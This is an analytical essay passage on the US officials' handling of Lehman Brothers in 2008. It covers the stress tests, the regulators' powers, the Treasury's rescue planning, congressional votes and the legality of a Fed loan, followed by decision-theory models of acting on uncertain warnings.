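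Lehman failed every version. Frontline's *From Bear to Lehman* (2012) reports the results:

| Test | Lehman's result |
|---|---|
| Full "Bear Stearns" run, May 2008 | $84 billion short of cash |
| "Bear Stearns Light", May 2008 | $15 billion short |
| Further test by the Federal Reserve, June 2008 | $15 billion short |
| Lehman's own test, June 2008 | more than $13 billion to spare |

Merrill Lynch also failed the June test, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley looked relatively sound. The tests had identified the right two firms, since Lehman went bankrupt in September and Merrill sold itself to Bank of America the same weekend. With only four firms, a random pick of two would have had a one in six chance of being right. But according to the New Bagehot Project, Geithner had already worried in March that if Bear Stearns collapsed, Lehman would be next, and then Merrill.

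The bankruptcy court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate Lehman's collapse, and his findings appear in Jenner & Block's *Examiner's Report*. The Baseline Scenario's *A Few Words on Lehman* (2010) quotes a passage saying that no agency appears to have "required any action of Lehman" after the stress tests. Valukas told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that Lehman's own stress tests had left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial property.

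Officials also placed too much trust in Lehman's accounts. When Rosengren asked in June whether a proper examination would give Lehman one of the two worst ratings, Angulo thought this unlikely, because the firm's capital was 12.5 percent of its assets, adjusted for risk. Bear Stearns had passed a similar test on the weekend it failed. Without the adjustment, Lehman's capital was about 4 percent of its assets. When Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed asked whether the leverage figures were reliable, Dudley said they were "pretty good". Valukas later found that Lehman had taken about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of May by treating repo loans as sales. Merrill Lynch says it warned the New York Fed and the SEC in March that Lehman was overstating its ready cash, but a New York Fed official was still citing Lehman's figure in July. On 10 September Lehman reported about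 $40 billion of ready cash. Two days later it could quickly turn less than $2 billion of that into money to pay its debts.

The SEC and the Federal Reserve didn't work well together. The SEC withheld two comparisons of the investment banks, saying they were drafts, and Cox said the Federal Reserve had been reluctant to share information too. The agencies didn't sign an information-sharing agreement until July. By the June meeting, the SEC had not finished its study of how Bear Stearns had lost its cash, and Lacker asked that the Federal Reserve do its own.

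Supervisors got some results. Lehman, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all reported sharply lower leverage in the second quarter, and the four firms held more cash than in March. Federal Reserve staff worked out how to lend hundreds of billions of dollars more without losing control of interest rates. On 30 July the Federal Reserve extended its loan facilities for investment banks to the end of January 2009. Nearly all of this helped firms that were short of cash, but nobody was trying to measure how much capital Lehman was missing.

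### Could anyone have forced Lehman to act?

No agency had clear legal power over the parent companies of investment banks. Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010) quotes Valukas's finding that a 1999 law had left this gap. The SEC supervised these companies under a voluntary programme. According to Courthouse News, Bernanke testified in 2010 that the Federal Reserve had only "the nuclear option" of letting Lehman fail. But Valukas thought the SEC could have used its programme to compel Lehman to act. Mary Schapiro, who became SEC chairman after the crisis, admitted that the agency could have pushed the limits of its authority further.

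The New York Fed had already shown that lending gave it some power. The broker Cantor Fitzgerald had borrowed about $500 million from the PDCF night after night. When the Fed asked for a written plan to stop, Cantor repaid everything ahead of schedule. The New York Fed also made Countrywide put up more collateral, raising the safety margin on its loans from about 7 to 20 percent. Kevin Warsh, a Federal Reserve governor, told his colleagues in June that they had "considerable leverage over these institutions" and suggested making PDCF loans more expensive.

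Such pressure was harder to apply to Lehman, which depended on the PDCF to reassure its lenders. A threat to shut it out was not believable, because doing so would probably have started the run that officials feared. Officials might have done better with a condition that applied to all four firms, such as raising capital before the Federal Reserve extended the facility beyond September. Geithner explained in June that he wanted the firms to become safer gradually, because selling assets too quickly would damage the markets that the Federal Reserve was trying to repair.

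The arithmetic supports his concern. Lehman had $26 billion of capital and $639 billion of assets, according to stories.finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*. If supervisors had told it to double its capital ratio, from about 4 to 8 percent, it could have raised about $25 billion, four times what it raised in June, and used the money to repay debt. Or it could have sold about $314 billion of assets, nearly half its total, if it could do so without losing money on any of them. Merrill's sale suggests that the losses on Lehman's worst assets alone could have been large.

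### Wasted time, a bad lesson, or a lost cause

Moral hazard is one explanation for Lehman's slowness. After the Bear Stearns rescue, Lehman's managers could expect a rescue too and wait for a better price instead of selling the firm or its assets. In March, Paulson started pressing Lehman's chief executive, Dick Fuld, to raise money or find a buyer, and Fuld seemed reluctant. Geithner told the Committee that the new facilities were designed to let the investment banks carry more risk than "the market probably now would permit".

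But Bear Stearns's fate gave other firms little reason to wait. Even at $10 a share, its shareholders had lost 94 percent of the peak value of their holdings, and Geithner told the Senate that no owner or executive would want to be in their position. Lehman did raise capital in June. Merrill had the same access to the PDCF and still sold its worst assets on terrible terms in July, so the expectation of a rescue cannot by itself explain why Fuld held out. The evidence is stronger that the rescue changed how lenders behaved. The PDCF kept them with Lehman, as it was meant to, and this gave Fuld more time to refuse low offers. Without it, Lehman might have sold itself in June, but it might equally have collapsed. Bear Stearns had been under that sort of pressure in March, and it found a buyer only with $29 billion of public money.

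Officials who defend their record say they did what they could for Lehman but had no power to save it. Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve economist, doubted in July that even very large loans would keep Lehman alive without a buyer, because borrowing from the Fed's Primary Dealer Credit Facility might frighten away its other lenders. Forcing Lehman to raise capital in the spring might have been enough if it was still solvent. Whether it was solvent depends heavily on the value of its real estate, which the officials inside the firm had not checked.

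The commission's majority concluded that the government was ill prepared for the crisis and that its inconsistent response added to the panic. KUNC's *Human Action and Inaction Caused 2008 Financial Crisis, Report Concludes* (2011) notes that only the panel's six Democrats endorsed these conclusions. The four Republicans dissented, and one dissent called the majority's account of the crisis "too broad". The emails and test results that the commission collected are better evidence than the majority's conclusions, which split the panel along party lines.

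The strongest argument from those documents that officials wasted time is that they could have prepared for Lehman's failure, even if nobody could have saved it. Geithner had warned the Senate in April that a sudden failure of Bear Stearns would have set off a rush to replace thousands of derivatives contracts (agreements, such as default swaps, whose value depends on other prices). Yet in August Parkinson wrote that staff were "at the early stages" of assessing the same danger at an investment bank. Some New York Fed officials were afraid to ask Lehman for its contracts because the request would be "a huge negative signal". Their worry was reasonable, but they could have asked all four firms at once, as they had with the stress tests. On 9 September, less than a week before the bankruptcy, Geithner asked his staff for a note on how Lehman differed from Bear Stearns.

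## Whether a large rescue was possible before a visible collapse

Officials' broader defence for the summer of 2008 is that only Congress could pay for a general rescue, and that it would not have done so until disaster was plain to everyone. The fullest version of this argument is in *The Financial Crisis* by Swagel (2009), who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy from December 2006 to January 2009. He writes that Paulson and Bernanke could get legislation passed only by telling Congress that the crisis was "at the doorstep", and that by then it might be too late to stop it.

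Asking Congress too early also carried a risk. Jester, Nason and Norton, who all worked at the Treasury at the time, recall a fear there that a refused request might itself cause the collapse (*Bank Capital, Phase 1*, 2018, drawing partly on Paulson's memoir *On the Brink*). Members of Congress also had little reason to expect a disaster. Before mid-September 2008, their own budget office was forecasting very slow growth, with unemployment rising from 5.4 percent in 2008 to 6.2 percent in 2009 (quoted in Mishkin's *Over the Cliff*).

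The fear that Congress would refuse justified waiting only if asking seemed more likely to lead to a collapse than waiting did. Suppose officials had thought in April 2008 that Congress had a 20 percent chance of agreeing, that approval would prevent a collapse, and that refusal would have a 50 percent chance of causing one. Asking would then have carried a 40 percent chance of collapse (0.8 × 0.5), and waiting would have made sense only if they thought its risk was below 40 percent.

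Officials probably misread the danger. Swagel writes that when the Federal Reserve began lending to investment banks in March 2008, this seemed to remove the risk that another large firm would suddenly run out of cash. Treasury staff expected housing to stop dragging on growth by the end of the year. In February they had predicted that unemployment would reach 6.5 percent or more if financial markets did worse than expected, and it reached 7.2 percent in December. So the political explanation for the delay depends partly on this misreading.

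### The "Break the Glass" plan

The Treasury did prepare a plan for a general rescue. Paulson asked his staff in February 2008 to work out options with the Federal Reserve, according to Jester and colleagues. Swagel and another Treasury official, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo and revised it more than a dozen times in March and April. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes how Paulson took them both to Bernanke's office in April to present the "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", named after a fire alarm behind glass. It had four options:

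| Option | How it would help banks |
|---|---|
| Buy mortgage securities from banks | Replaces assets that nobody will trade with cash |
| Insure the securities | Limits banks' further losses |
| Buy shares in banks | Adds capital directly |
| Refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee | Fewer borrowers default, so the securities gain value |

Swagel and Kashkari had in mind a $500 billion fund. They used the work of Greenlaw and colleagues to estimate that American financial firms would lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities. They expected a mix of asset purchases, public capital and private capital to roughly offset the losses.

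Besides Congress, the Treasury's own views were an obstacle to a large rescue. Paulson preferred buying securities from banks to buying shares in them, although buying securities adds much less capital per dollar. If a bank values a security at $60 and the Treasury pays $66 for it, the bank's capital rises by $6. Spending the same $66 on new shares in the bank would raise its capital by $66. Paulson believed that announcing a large purchase fund would raise the price of all such securities, including those that banks kept. He also opposed anything that resembled nationalisation. Jester and colleagues, who helped design the eventual purchase of bank shares, write that the idea was "anathema to our deeply held policy views".

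Swagel says the plan stayed unused because it was "unimaginable" that Congress would approve such a fund while the economy was growing and the government was only starting to send out tax rebates. He thought approval was "doubly unimaginable" if the Treasury did not have to use the fund immediately.

The plan is important evidence that some Treasury staff thought, five months before Lehman failed, that the problem "reflected inadequate capital rather than insufficient liquidity", as Swagel writes. But people make emergency plans for events they think unlikely, and Swagel's account suggests that the staff hoped not to need this one.

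The plan was far from ready in September, and the need for a vote in Congress does not explain why. When economists discussed Swagel's paper in 2009, David Romer asked why six months of work had produced such a minimal bill. The Treasury's first proposal was three pages long. Advisers then told the Treasury that it would probably take until December to run even test auctions, because banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities. Luigi Zingales, another economist at the discussion, compared this to a hurricane plan that starts working two months after the hurricane. Staff could have designed the auctions in the spring without a vote, though consulting many outsiders would have risked a leak.

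### What Congress did in 2008

Congress voted on large economic measures several times that year, and its decisions are a partial test of the officials' claim.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tax rebates and business tax breaks, February | Became law about six weeks after the administration proposed them |
| Support for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, July | Passed the House with all but 3 Democrats and 45 of 194 Republicans in favour |
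| $700 billion rescue fund, 29 September | The House rejected it by 228 to 205 |
| Amended rescue fund, 3 October | The House passed it by 263 to 171 |

In February the Treasury was too pessimistic about Congress. The Treasury's legislative staff reported one morning that a compromise on the tax measures could be weeks away, and House leaders agreed to the details that evening. But it is much easier for Congress to send voters nearly $100 billion than to give money to banks.

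The July law is a better comparison. Paulson asked for it on 13 July, and it took effect 17 days later. It let the Treasury lend to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and buy their shares until the end of 2009, limited only by the ceiling on the national debt, which Congress raised by $800 billion. Neither company had defaulted, and their regulator was still saying that they had enough capital. Paulson told Congress that he might never need to use powers this large, which he compared to a "bazooka". The Treasury did not use them for more than five weeks. Congress could therefore approve a rescue fund that the government would not use immediately.

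However, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were easier to help than ordinary banks, because they had government charters and their falling share prices had made the trouble visible. The law that let the Treasury support them also gave Democrats up to $300 billion of insurance for refinanced mortgages. The Treasury's new authority did not calm investors for long. Fannie Mae paid 0.65 percentage points more interest than the Treasury on five-year bonds in early June, and 0.94 points more on 5 September. In August, a Morgan Stanley team working for the Treasury concluded that both companies looked deeply insolvent.

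The first vote on the $700 billion fund is the officials' best evidence. The House rejected it two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, when lenders were turning away even sound companies. Twelve more votes would have passed it, but if Congress hesitated then, it would very probably have refused in April. The S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent on the day of the vote, which also supports the fear that a refusal could do harm. But part of that fall only reversed gains from 18 September, when shares jumped at the first news of a plan.

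Paulson could have sounded out congressional leaders privately in the spring, but the news might well have leaked. Stocks jumped on 18 September after Senator Schumer said publicly that a "comprehensive solution" was coming. Swagel says nobody at the Treasury could work out how much Schumer knew.

Waiting for a visible collapse also did harm. Paulson and Bernanke had to frighten Congress to get the rescue money, and they frightened the public too. Swagel accepts that the way they asked for it must have contributed to the sudden drop in spending that autumn.

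A request for $500 billion for banks would therefore probably have failed in April. It would have had a better chance in July or August. Congress had just given the Treasury open-ended power to buy shares in two failing financial companies, although fewer than a quarter of House Republicans were in favour. Swagel says Congress would never have passed a bill openly meant to buy bank shares, but the October law let the Treasury buy any financial instrument it considered necessary for stability. Within two weeks of the law's passage, the Treasury had offered banks $250 billion in capital.

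### What predicted members' votes

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, studied how House members voted on the July and October laws. They used credit records to measure what share of mortgage debt in each district was at least 30 days overdue at the end of 2007. They also collected members' donations from the finance, insurance and real estate industries, and a score for how conservative each member's past votes had been. Their basic model was:

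chance of a yes vote = a + b × mortgage defaults + c × donations + d × conservatism

The analysis of the July law covered only Republicans, because nearly all Democrats had voted yes. In the average Republican district, 5.5 percent of mortgage debt was overdue. An increase of 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation) made a Republican 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Members responded to the rise in mortgage defaults since 2005 and ignored overdue car loans and credit card debt. The effect of defaults was about twice as large in closely contested districts.

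In the October vote, mortgage defaults made no significant difference overall, but donations from the industry did. A member whose donations were one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) was about 6 points more likely to vote yes. Past donations had no effect on the 24 members who were retiring and no longer needed campaign money, which suggests that donations influenced votes and didn't just go to members who already agreed with the industry. This is a small group, and Mian and colleagues are cautious about the result.

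Conservative members responded much less to either kind of pressure. The table shows by how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation rise in defaults or donations changed the chance of a yes vote.

| Member's ideology | Defaults, July law (Republicans only) | Donations, October law (all members) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more liberal than average | +21 | +12 |
| Average | +11 | +5.5 |
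| One standard deviation more conservative | almost none | almost none |

An earlier bank rescue would have needed votes from Democrats and the less conservative Republicans. Mortgage defaults had already risen sharply by the end of 2007, but members of Congress responded mainly by voting to help homeowners, not banks.

Fifty-eight members voted no on 29 September and yes on 3 October. The study also found that opponents of the first bill were more likely to switch if their districts had more mortgage defaults or more people working in finance. It is hard to say what changed their minds, because share prices crashed between the votes, and the new bill raised the deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 and added up to $150 billion of tax breaks. These votes don't show how the same members would have voted in the spring, before most of their constituents had noticed a crisis.

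Polls gave members of Congress little guidance, because the answers depended on the wording. Between 19 and 22 September, the Pew Research Center asked whether the government was right to be "potentially investing billions to try and keep financial institutions and markets secure". People said it was, by 57 to 30 percent. On the same days, a Los Angeles Times/Bloomberg poll asked whether the government should use "taxpayers' dollars" to rescue failing private firms. Only 31 percent supported a rescue, and 55 percent chose the alternative answer, that this was not the government's responsibility.

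Zingales helped run a survey of more than 1,000 households in December 2008. Eighty percent of respondents said the way the government had intervened made them less confident about investing. Most also wanted the government to regulate financial markets, so he thinks people objected more to how it had intervened than to intervention itself.

### Was it illegal to save Lehman?

Officials give a legal reason for letting Lehman fail. Under Section 13(3), the Federal Reserve could lend to an investment bank only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Bernanke told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that saving Lehman would have meant "breaking the law". He repeated in his memoir, *The Courage to Act*, that the firm did not have enough collateral.

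Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, rejects this after examining Lehman's accounts, the Federal Reserve's records, and the evidence gathered by the commission and the bankruptcy examiner. He compares the cash Lehman needed with its collateral in two cases.

| | Worst possible run | Likely need over weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Cash needed | $455 billion | $88 billion |
| Collateral | $570 billion | at least $131 billion |
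| Collateral per dollar of loan | $1.25 | $1.49 |

In the worst case, every lender leaves except those whose loans are not due for at least a year. Lehman owed about $570 billion, including $115 billion of this long-term debt, so it would have to find $455 billion. As it repaid its secured lenders, it would get back the assets it had pledged as collateral, which it could then pledge to the Federal Reserve.

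This calculation leaves little room for error. If the Federal Reserve had lent only 80 cents per dollar of assets, Lehman could have borrowed $456 billion, which was barely enough, and a bigger discount might have been justified for its commercial property. The likely case is more convincing, because the collateral would have covered the loan even if it sold for only 68 percent of its stated value. Ball counted only assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility already accepted, so the Federal Reserve probably did not need to authorise a new programme.

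Lehman's solvency is less clear. It reported $28 billion of shareholders' equity, but other firms thought it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its equity between −$2 billion and $13 billion. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that the firm was solvent, that the Federal Reserve could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis. Ball points out that Section 13(3) did not require borrowers to be solvent in 2008. A lender with good collateral can be repaid in full even when the borrower's other creditors are not.

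Ball's evidence about the officials' motives is stronger. He found no sign in the surviving records from before the bankruptcy that anyone checked whether Lehman had enough collateral, or that legal limits constrained officials. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that officials had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. He did not cite a lack of collateral until 7 October. When the commission later asked him how large the shortfall had been, he did not give a figure. The New York Fed's chief lawyer, Thomas Baxter, testified that a loan to Lehman's parent company "was never seriously considered".

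The Federal Reserve also treated other firms more generously. It refused to lend to Lehman's London business, but a week later it agreed to lend to the London businesses of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. It lent to AIG against shares in privately held insurance companies, even though the value of those shares was very uncertain. Fortune (2014) accepts that the Treasury may have had no means of saving Lehman, but calls the Federal Reserve's claim "much more dubious".

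The lack of a record does not prove that nobody raised the legal problem, since much of that weekend's business took place in meetings and phone calls. But if insufficient collateral had been the reason for the decision, someone should have been able to say how large the shortfall was. The official inquiry, the FCIC, gave financial, political, practical and philosophical reasons for the decision, and also reported Bernanke's view that Lehman would have failed even with a loan. Ball thinks Paulson made the decision, although Paulson had no legal authority over the Federal Reserve's loans. Ball also thinks officials gave in to political opposition and underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would do.

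The law was therefore probably not the reason officials let Lehman fail, though a rescue might not have worked. Even a successful loan to Lehman would not have given the other banks more capital.

### How far to trust the memoirs

Paulson published his memoir in 2010, Geithner in 2014 and Bernanke in 2015. Prospect's *Ben Bernanke* finds that Bernanke's account does not differ much from the other two. This agreement is weak evidence that Congress and the law ruled out earlier action, because the three men made many of the key decisions together and that explanation would clear all of them of blame for the delay. Zingales makes a similar objection to Swagel's paper, arguing that any decision can look like the best one if its defender chooses the constraints. Swagel expected readers to find the paper "defensive, if not outright self-serving".

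Passages that embarrass the officials are more useful. *Ben Bernanke is wrong about the fall of Lehman* (Wallison, 2015) quotes one from Geithner's memoir about a conference call on 11 September 2008, four days before Lehman's bankruptcy. Paulson said on the call that he "could not support another Bear Stearns solution", and gave his reputation, not Lehman's collateral, as the reason.

Bernanke writes that he and Paulson "had agreed in advance to be vague" about why Lehman failed, to avoid frightening markets. But this admission also helps his case, because it explains why he did not mention collateral when he first testified. Wallison also has a position to defend, since he served on the inquiry commission and thinks officials should not have rescued Bear Stearns either.

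Records made at the time are a better check. In *Was Bernanke Courageous?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), the legal scholar Kathryn Judge compares the memoirs with the FOMC transcripts. On 21 January 2008, Bernanke told the Committee that the evidence suggested the United States was already in one of the five worst financial crises in any industrial nation since 1945. So he had recognised a grave crisis almost eight months before Lehman failed, even if he did not yet think that large banks were insolvent.

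### What officials could have done without Congress

Paulson tried to persuade banks to raise capital, and financial firms sold more than $83 billion of new shares in the second half of 2007. He spoke privately to other bank chiefs, but most refused because they did not want to dilute their shareholders' stakes or look weak. He also asked Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan to set up a fund of at least $75 billion to buy assets from struggling structured investment vehicles. The banks could not agree on prices, and the fund never opened.

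Swagel says that academics who want the government to "force" banks to do something should name the law that allows it. But the government could put heavy pressure on banks without such a law, as it did on 13 October 2008, when the heads of nine large banks accepted public capital that the Treasury had no power to make them take. Zingales argues that the Federal Reserve could have ordered banks to raise a large amount of capital, with the Treasury supplying whatever private investors would not. Before October, though, the Treasury had no money for this. Without that money, a bank that tried and failed to raise the capital would have shown everyone how weak it was.

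Several other steps needed neither a new law nor public capital:

- The Treasury could have drafted a full bill, designed the auctions and worked out terms for buying bank shares.
- The Federal Reserve could have made its loans to investment banks conditional on much better information about their assets and trading partners.
- It could also have asked the firms it was lending to how much AIG owed them. AIG's chief executive met Geithner twice in July 2008 and hinted that the company might need help, but Judge says the Federal Reserve made almost no effort to learn more.
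- Supervisors could have asked all the large banks together to suspend their dividends and raise capital.

The government could offer some very large guarantees without a vote in Congress. On 19 September the Treasury used its own emergency fund to guarantee money market funds. In October the FDIC guaranteed banks' new debt under an emergency clause in a 1991 law. Zingales thinks it is unclear whether this guarantee or the new capital did more to calm markets that month. However, officials would have found it hard to justify such guarantees in the spring, when markets were recovering. The guarantees would also have moved the banks' losses to the public if the banks turned out to be insolvent.

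Suspending dividends would have been much less drastic. But even in October, when the Treasury was setting conditions on its own money, it let banks keep paying dividends at the existing rate. Jester and colleagues say a ban would have discouraged many banks from taking part.

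## What theory says about acting on uncertain warnings

The last of the five explanations for the delay is that waiting was reasonable given what officials knew at the time. In the spring of 2008, they could have suspended bank dividends or drafted a rescue bill without a vote in Congress. But precautions have drawbacks even when the danger passes, as it had in several earlier scares. Economists have worked out when waiting is reasonable, though their rules need numbers that officials often did not have.

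### Probability, loss and cost

The simplest rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of disaster, L is the loss that acting would avoid if the disaster came, and C is the cost of acting. L is usually less than the total damage, because few measures prevent all of it.

Suppose that making every large bank suspend its dividend would cost the economy $10 billion and prevent $250 billion of damage if a crisis occurred. The suspension is worth ordering if the chance of a crisis is above 4 percent. If crises begin in 1 percent of quarters, an official with no other information should leave dividends alone.

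Now suppose an alarm goes off. As in the earlier example of a warning indicator, it catches 80 percent of crises but also goes off in 10 percent of calm quarters. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new chance of a crisis:

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 = 7.5%

The top of the fraction is the chance of a crisis with an alarm, and the bottom is the chance of any alarm, correct or false. Although most alarms are false, the official should now suspend dividends, because the expected damage is 7.5 percent of $250 billion, or almost $19 billion, and suspending them costs $10 billion. Over 1,000 quarters, an official who always heeded the alarm would act 107 times at a total cost of $1.07 trillion. Only 8 of those actions would be needed, but they would avoid $2 trillion of damage.

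After a dozen needless suspensions, this official would have a terrible reputation. Banks and politicians would resist the next suspension, which would raise the cost of acting. Once that cost passed $19 billion, acting on a single alarm would no longer be worthwhile.

A second alarm helps more if it is independent of the first. If it is independent and equally accurate, the chance of a crisis rises to 39 percent. But the Libor-OIS spread and the premiums on banks' credit default swaps are not independent, because both rise when lenders are nervous. If the second alarm also sounds for 90 percent of correct first alarms and 50 percent of false ones, the chance rises only to about 13 percent.

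The same chance can justify one measure and not another, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided in a crisis | Worth doing if the chance of a crisis is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a rescue plan | $0.1 billion | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Suspend dividends at all large banks | $10 billion | $250 billion | 4% |
| Put public capital into all large banks | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 20% |

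### The value of waiting

This rule treats the choice as now or never, but officials could wait a few months and then decide. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises increases the expected profit to $386 in today's money. The firm gives up a year's sales, but it avoids the risk of having paid $800 for a factory worth only $550.

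Waiting is not always best. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the risk of building. But the value of waiting can be large. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found, in simulations with numbers it considered reasonable, that a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

Ben Bernanke helped develop this theory long before he ran the Federal Reserve. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), he showed that an investor should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the size of the possible mistake multiplied by the chance that the next news will reveal it. Only possible bad news is a reason to wait, because an investor who has already committed will benefit from good news anyway. Uncertainty is no reason to wait if it will not shrink soon.

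The same rule applies to a bank rescue. Suppose officials in April 2008 saw an 80 percent chance that news by July would show that a general purchase of bank shares was unnecessary. If they had already bought the shares, they would then regret $100 billion of costs, so the expected regret from acting in April is $80 billion. Suppose also that a collapse before July would cost $1 trillion more than acting in April. Officials should then have waited only if they put the chance of such a collapse below 8 percent.

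Market prices could not show whether the chance of a general collapse was below 8 percent. The Libor-OIS spread gave only a rough upper limit on the chance that one of sixteen banks would fail, and one failure would not necessarily cause a general collapse.

The risk from waiting also accumulates. An official who accepts a 5 percent risk of collapse each quarter accepts a 19 percent risk over a year, even if each decision to wait looks sensible on its own.

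### Small steps or large ones

An official who has decided to act may still not know how well a measure will work. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) shows that this uncertainty can be a reason to do less. Suppose spending is 2 points too low, and each unit of stimulus will add either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal odds. Using 2 units would close the gap on average, but an official who wants to minimize the average squared miss would use 1.6.

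| Stimulus | Result if the effect is weak | Result if the effect is strong | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 units | 1.2 points short | 0.4 points over | 0.80 |
| 2 units | 1 point short | 1 point over | 1.00 |
| 3 units | 0.5 points short | 2.5 points over | 3.25 |

A larger dose also has a more uncertain effect. The best dose is the gap times m ÷ (m² + v), where m is the average effect of one unit and v is the variance of that effect. In this example, the gap is 2, m is 1 and v is 0.25, so the best dose is 1.6. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that he often thought of this result while in office, and that "a little stodginess" suited a central bank.

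The argument for small steps holds only if falling short is no worse than overshooting by the same amount. If a shortfall of more than half a point would start a panic, the smallest dose that rules out a panic is 3 units, nearly twice the cautious dose.

Small steps also work badly when a problem grows. Suppose banks are short of $5 billion of capital, and forced sales and new defaults double any remaining shortage every quarter. If the government supplies half of what is missing each quarter, the other half grows back to $5 billion. After a year the government has spent $10 billion and the banks are still $5 billion short, although $5 billion at the start would have ended the problem.

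Federal Reserve officials understood this at the time. In *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, a speech on 19 October 2007, Bernanke (2007) quoted Blinder on stodginess but said that Brainard's principle may not always hold, and that stronger action may be justified to prevent very damaging outcomes. Mishkin (2008) went further in January 2008, in *Monetary Policy Flexibility, Risk Management, and Financial Disruptions*. He pointed out that the standard models measured the harm from missing a target by the square of the miss and assumed that shocks followed a bell curve, so the danger of an extreme outcome did not affect the recommended policy. He argued that in a financial disruption the central bank should cut rates early and decisively as insurance, even if the most likely outcome was fairly benign. It could reverse some of the cuts if markets recovered. He admitted that nobody yet had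 a formal model of how to do this.

The Federal Reserve cut its main rate by 1.25 points later that month, so it is hard to argue that its leaders failed to act in 2008 because they believed in small steps on principle. But Mishkin's argument was about interest rates, which a central bank can raise again at its next meeting. Public capital is harder to take back, so an official could have accepted his case for large rate cuts and still wanted to wait before buying shares in banks. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) identifies another problem with Brainard's principle. A cautious response makes sense if the central bank takes the public's behaviour as given, but following the principle leads it to do too little. Something similar could happen in a bank run, since lenders who expect a weak response have more reason to withdraw their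 money.

### How banks and lenders react

Banks take more risk if they expect a rescue, as King argued during the Northern Rock crisis. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) explains why they tend to take the same risks. Some costs of a rescue are fixed. A cut in interest rates, for example, affects the whole economy whether two banks or twenty are in trouble. A rescue is therefore easier to justify when many banks are in trouble, which gives each bank a reason to take the risks that others are taking.

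Suppose there are ten banks, a rescue has a fixed cost of $100 billion, and each failure would cost the economy $15 billion. The government will step in only if at least seven banks are in trouble. A bank that gambles alone cannot expect a rescue. But if the other nine are gambling, the tenth can expect to be rescued with them, and will earn less than they do if it plays safe. Farhi and Tirole conclude that authorities in the crisis "had few options" once so many banks depended on short-term debt, and that they should have limited that debt beforehand. Breaking up large banks would not have helped in this model, because the smaller banks would still have taken the same risks together.

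The model also gives a reason for the order in which officials acted. When a government cannot tell which banks are in trouble, cheap borrowing is a good way to help because it mostly benefits banks that need to borrow. Gifts of capital also go to banks that don't need them, so they are worth adding only when a large fraction of banks is in trouble. American officials cut rates and lent first, and supplied capital to the banks as a group only in October 2008. This match is weak support for the officials' judgement, because Farhi and Tirole built their model after the crisis to explain what governments had done.

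Lenders also react to what officials say. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want to act on the facts but also want to do what others are doing. If they already have information of their own, more public information can make them worse off, because they may give an announcement too much weight, knowing that everyone else has heard it. A reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that Morris and Shin's model favours transparency, so the model is not a general case for secrecy.

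A public warning can cause a bank run even if it tells lenders nothing new about the bank's assets. Suppose each lender who stays will earn $5 if the bank survives and lose $40 if it fails. Staying is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 5 ÷ 45, or about 11 percent. Each lender privately puts the chance at 5 percent, so they all stay. Then an official says publicly that the bank looks weak. The lenders already knew this, but each now sees a 15 percent chance that the others will leave and bring the bank down, so they all leave.

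This is a good reason for officials to keep a warning about one bank private until they have a guarantee or new capital ready. It is a weaker reason for not acting at all, since they could have approached all the large banks together.

### Hindsight

Anyone who judges these decisions today knows that Lehman failed and a panic followed. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes experiments on the effect of such knowledge. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group was not told what had happened. Each of the four other groups read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as true, so three of them had been told something false.

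| Outcome of the war | Average chance given by students not told the outcome | Average chance given by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across all the events, hearing that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its likelihood by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts they considered important. Students told that the British had won gave much more weight than others to the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks.

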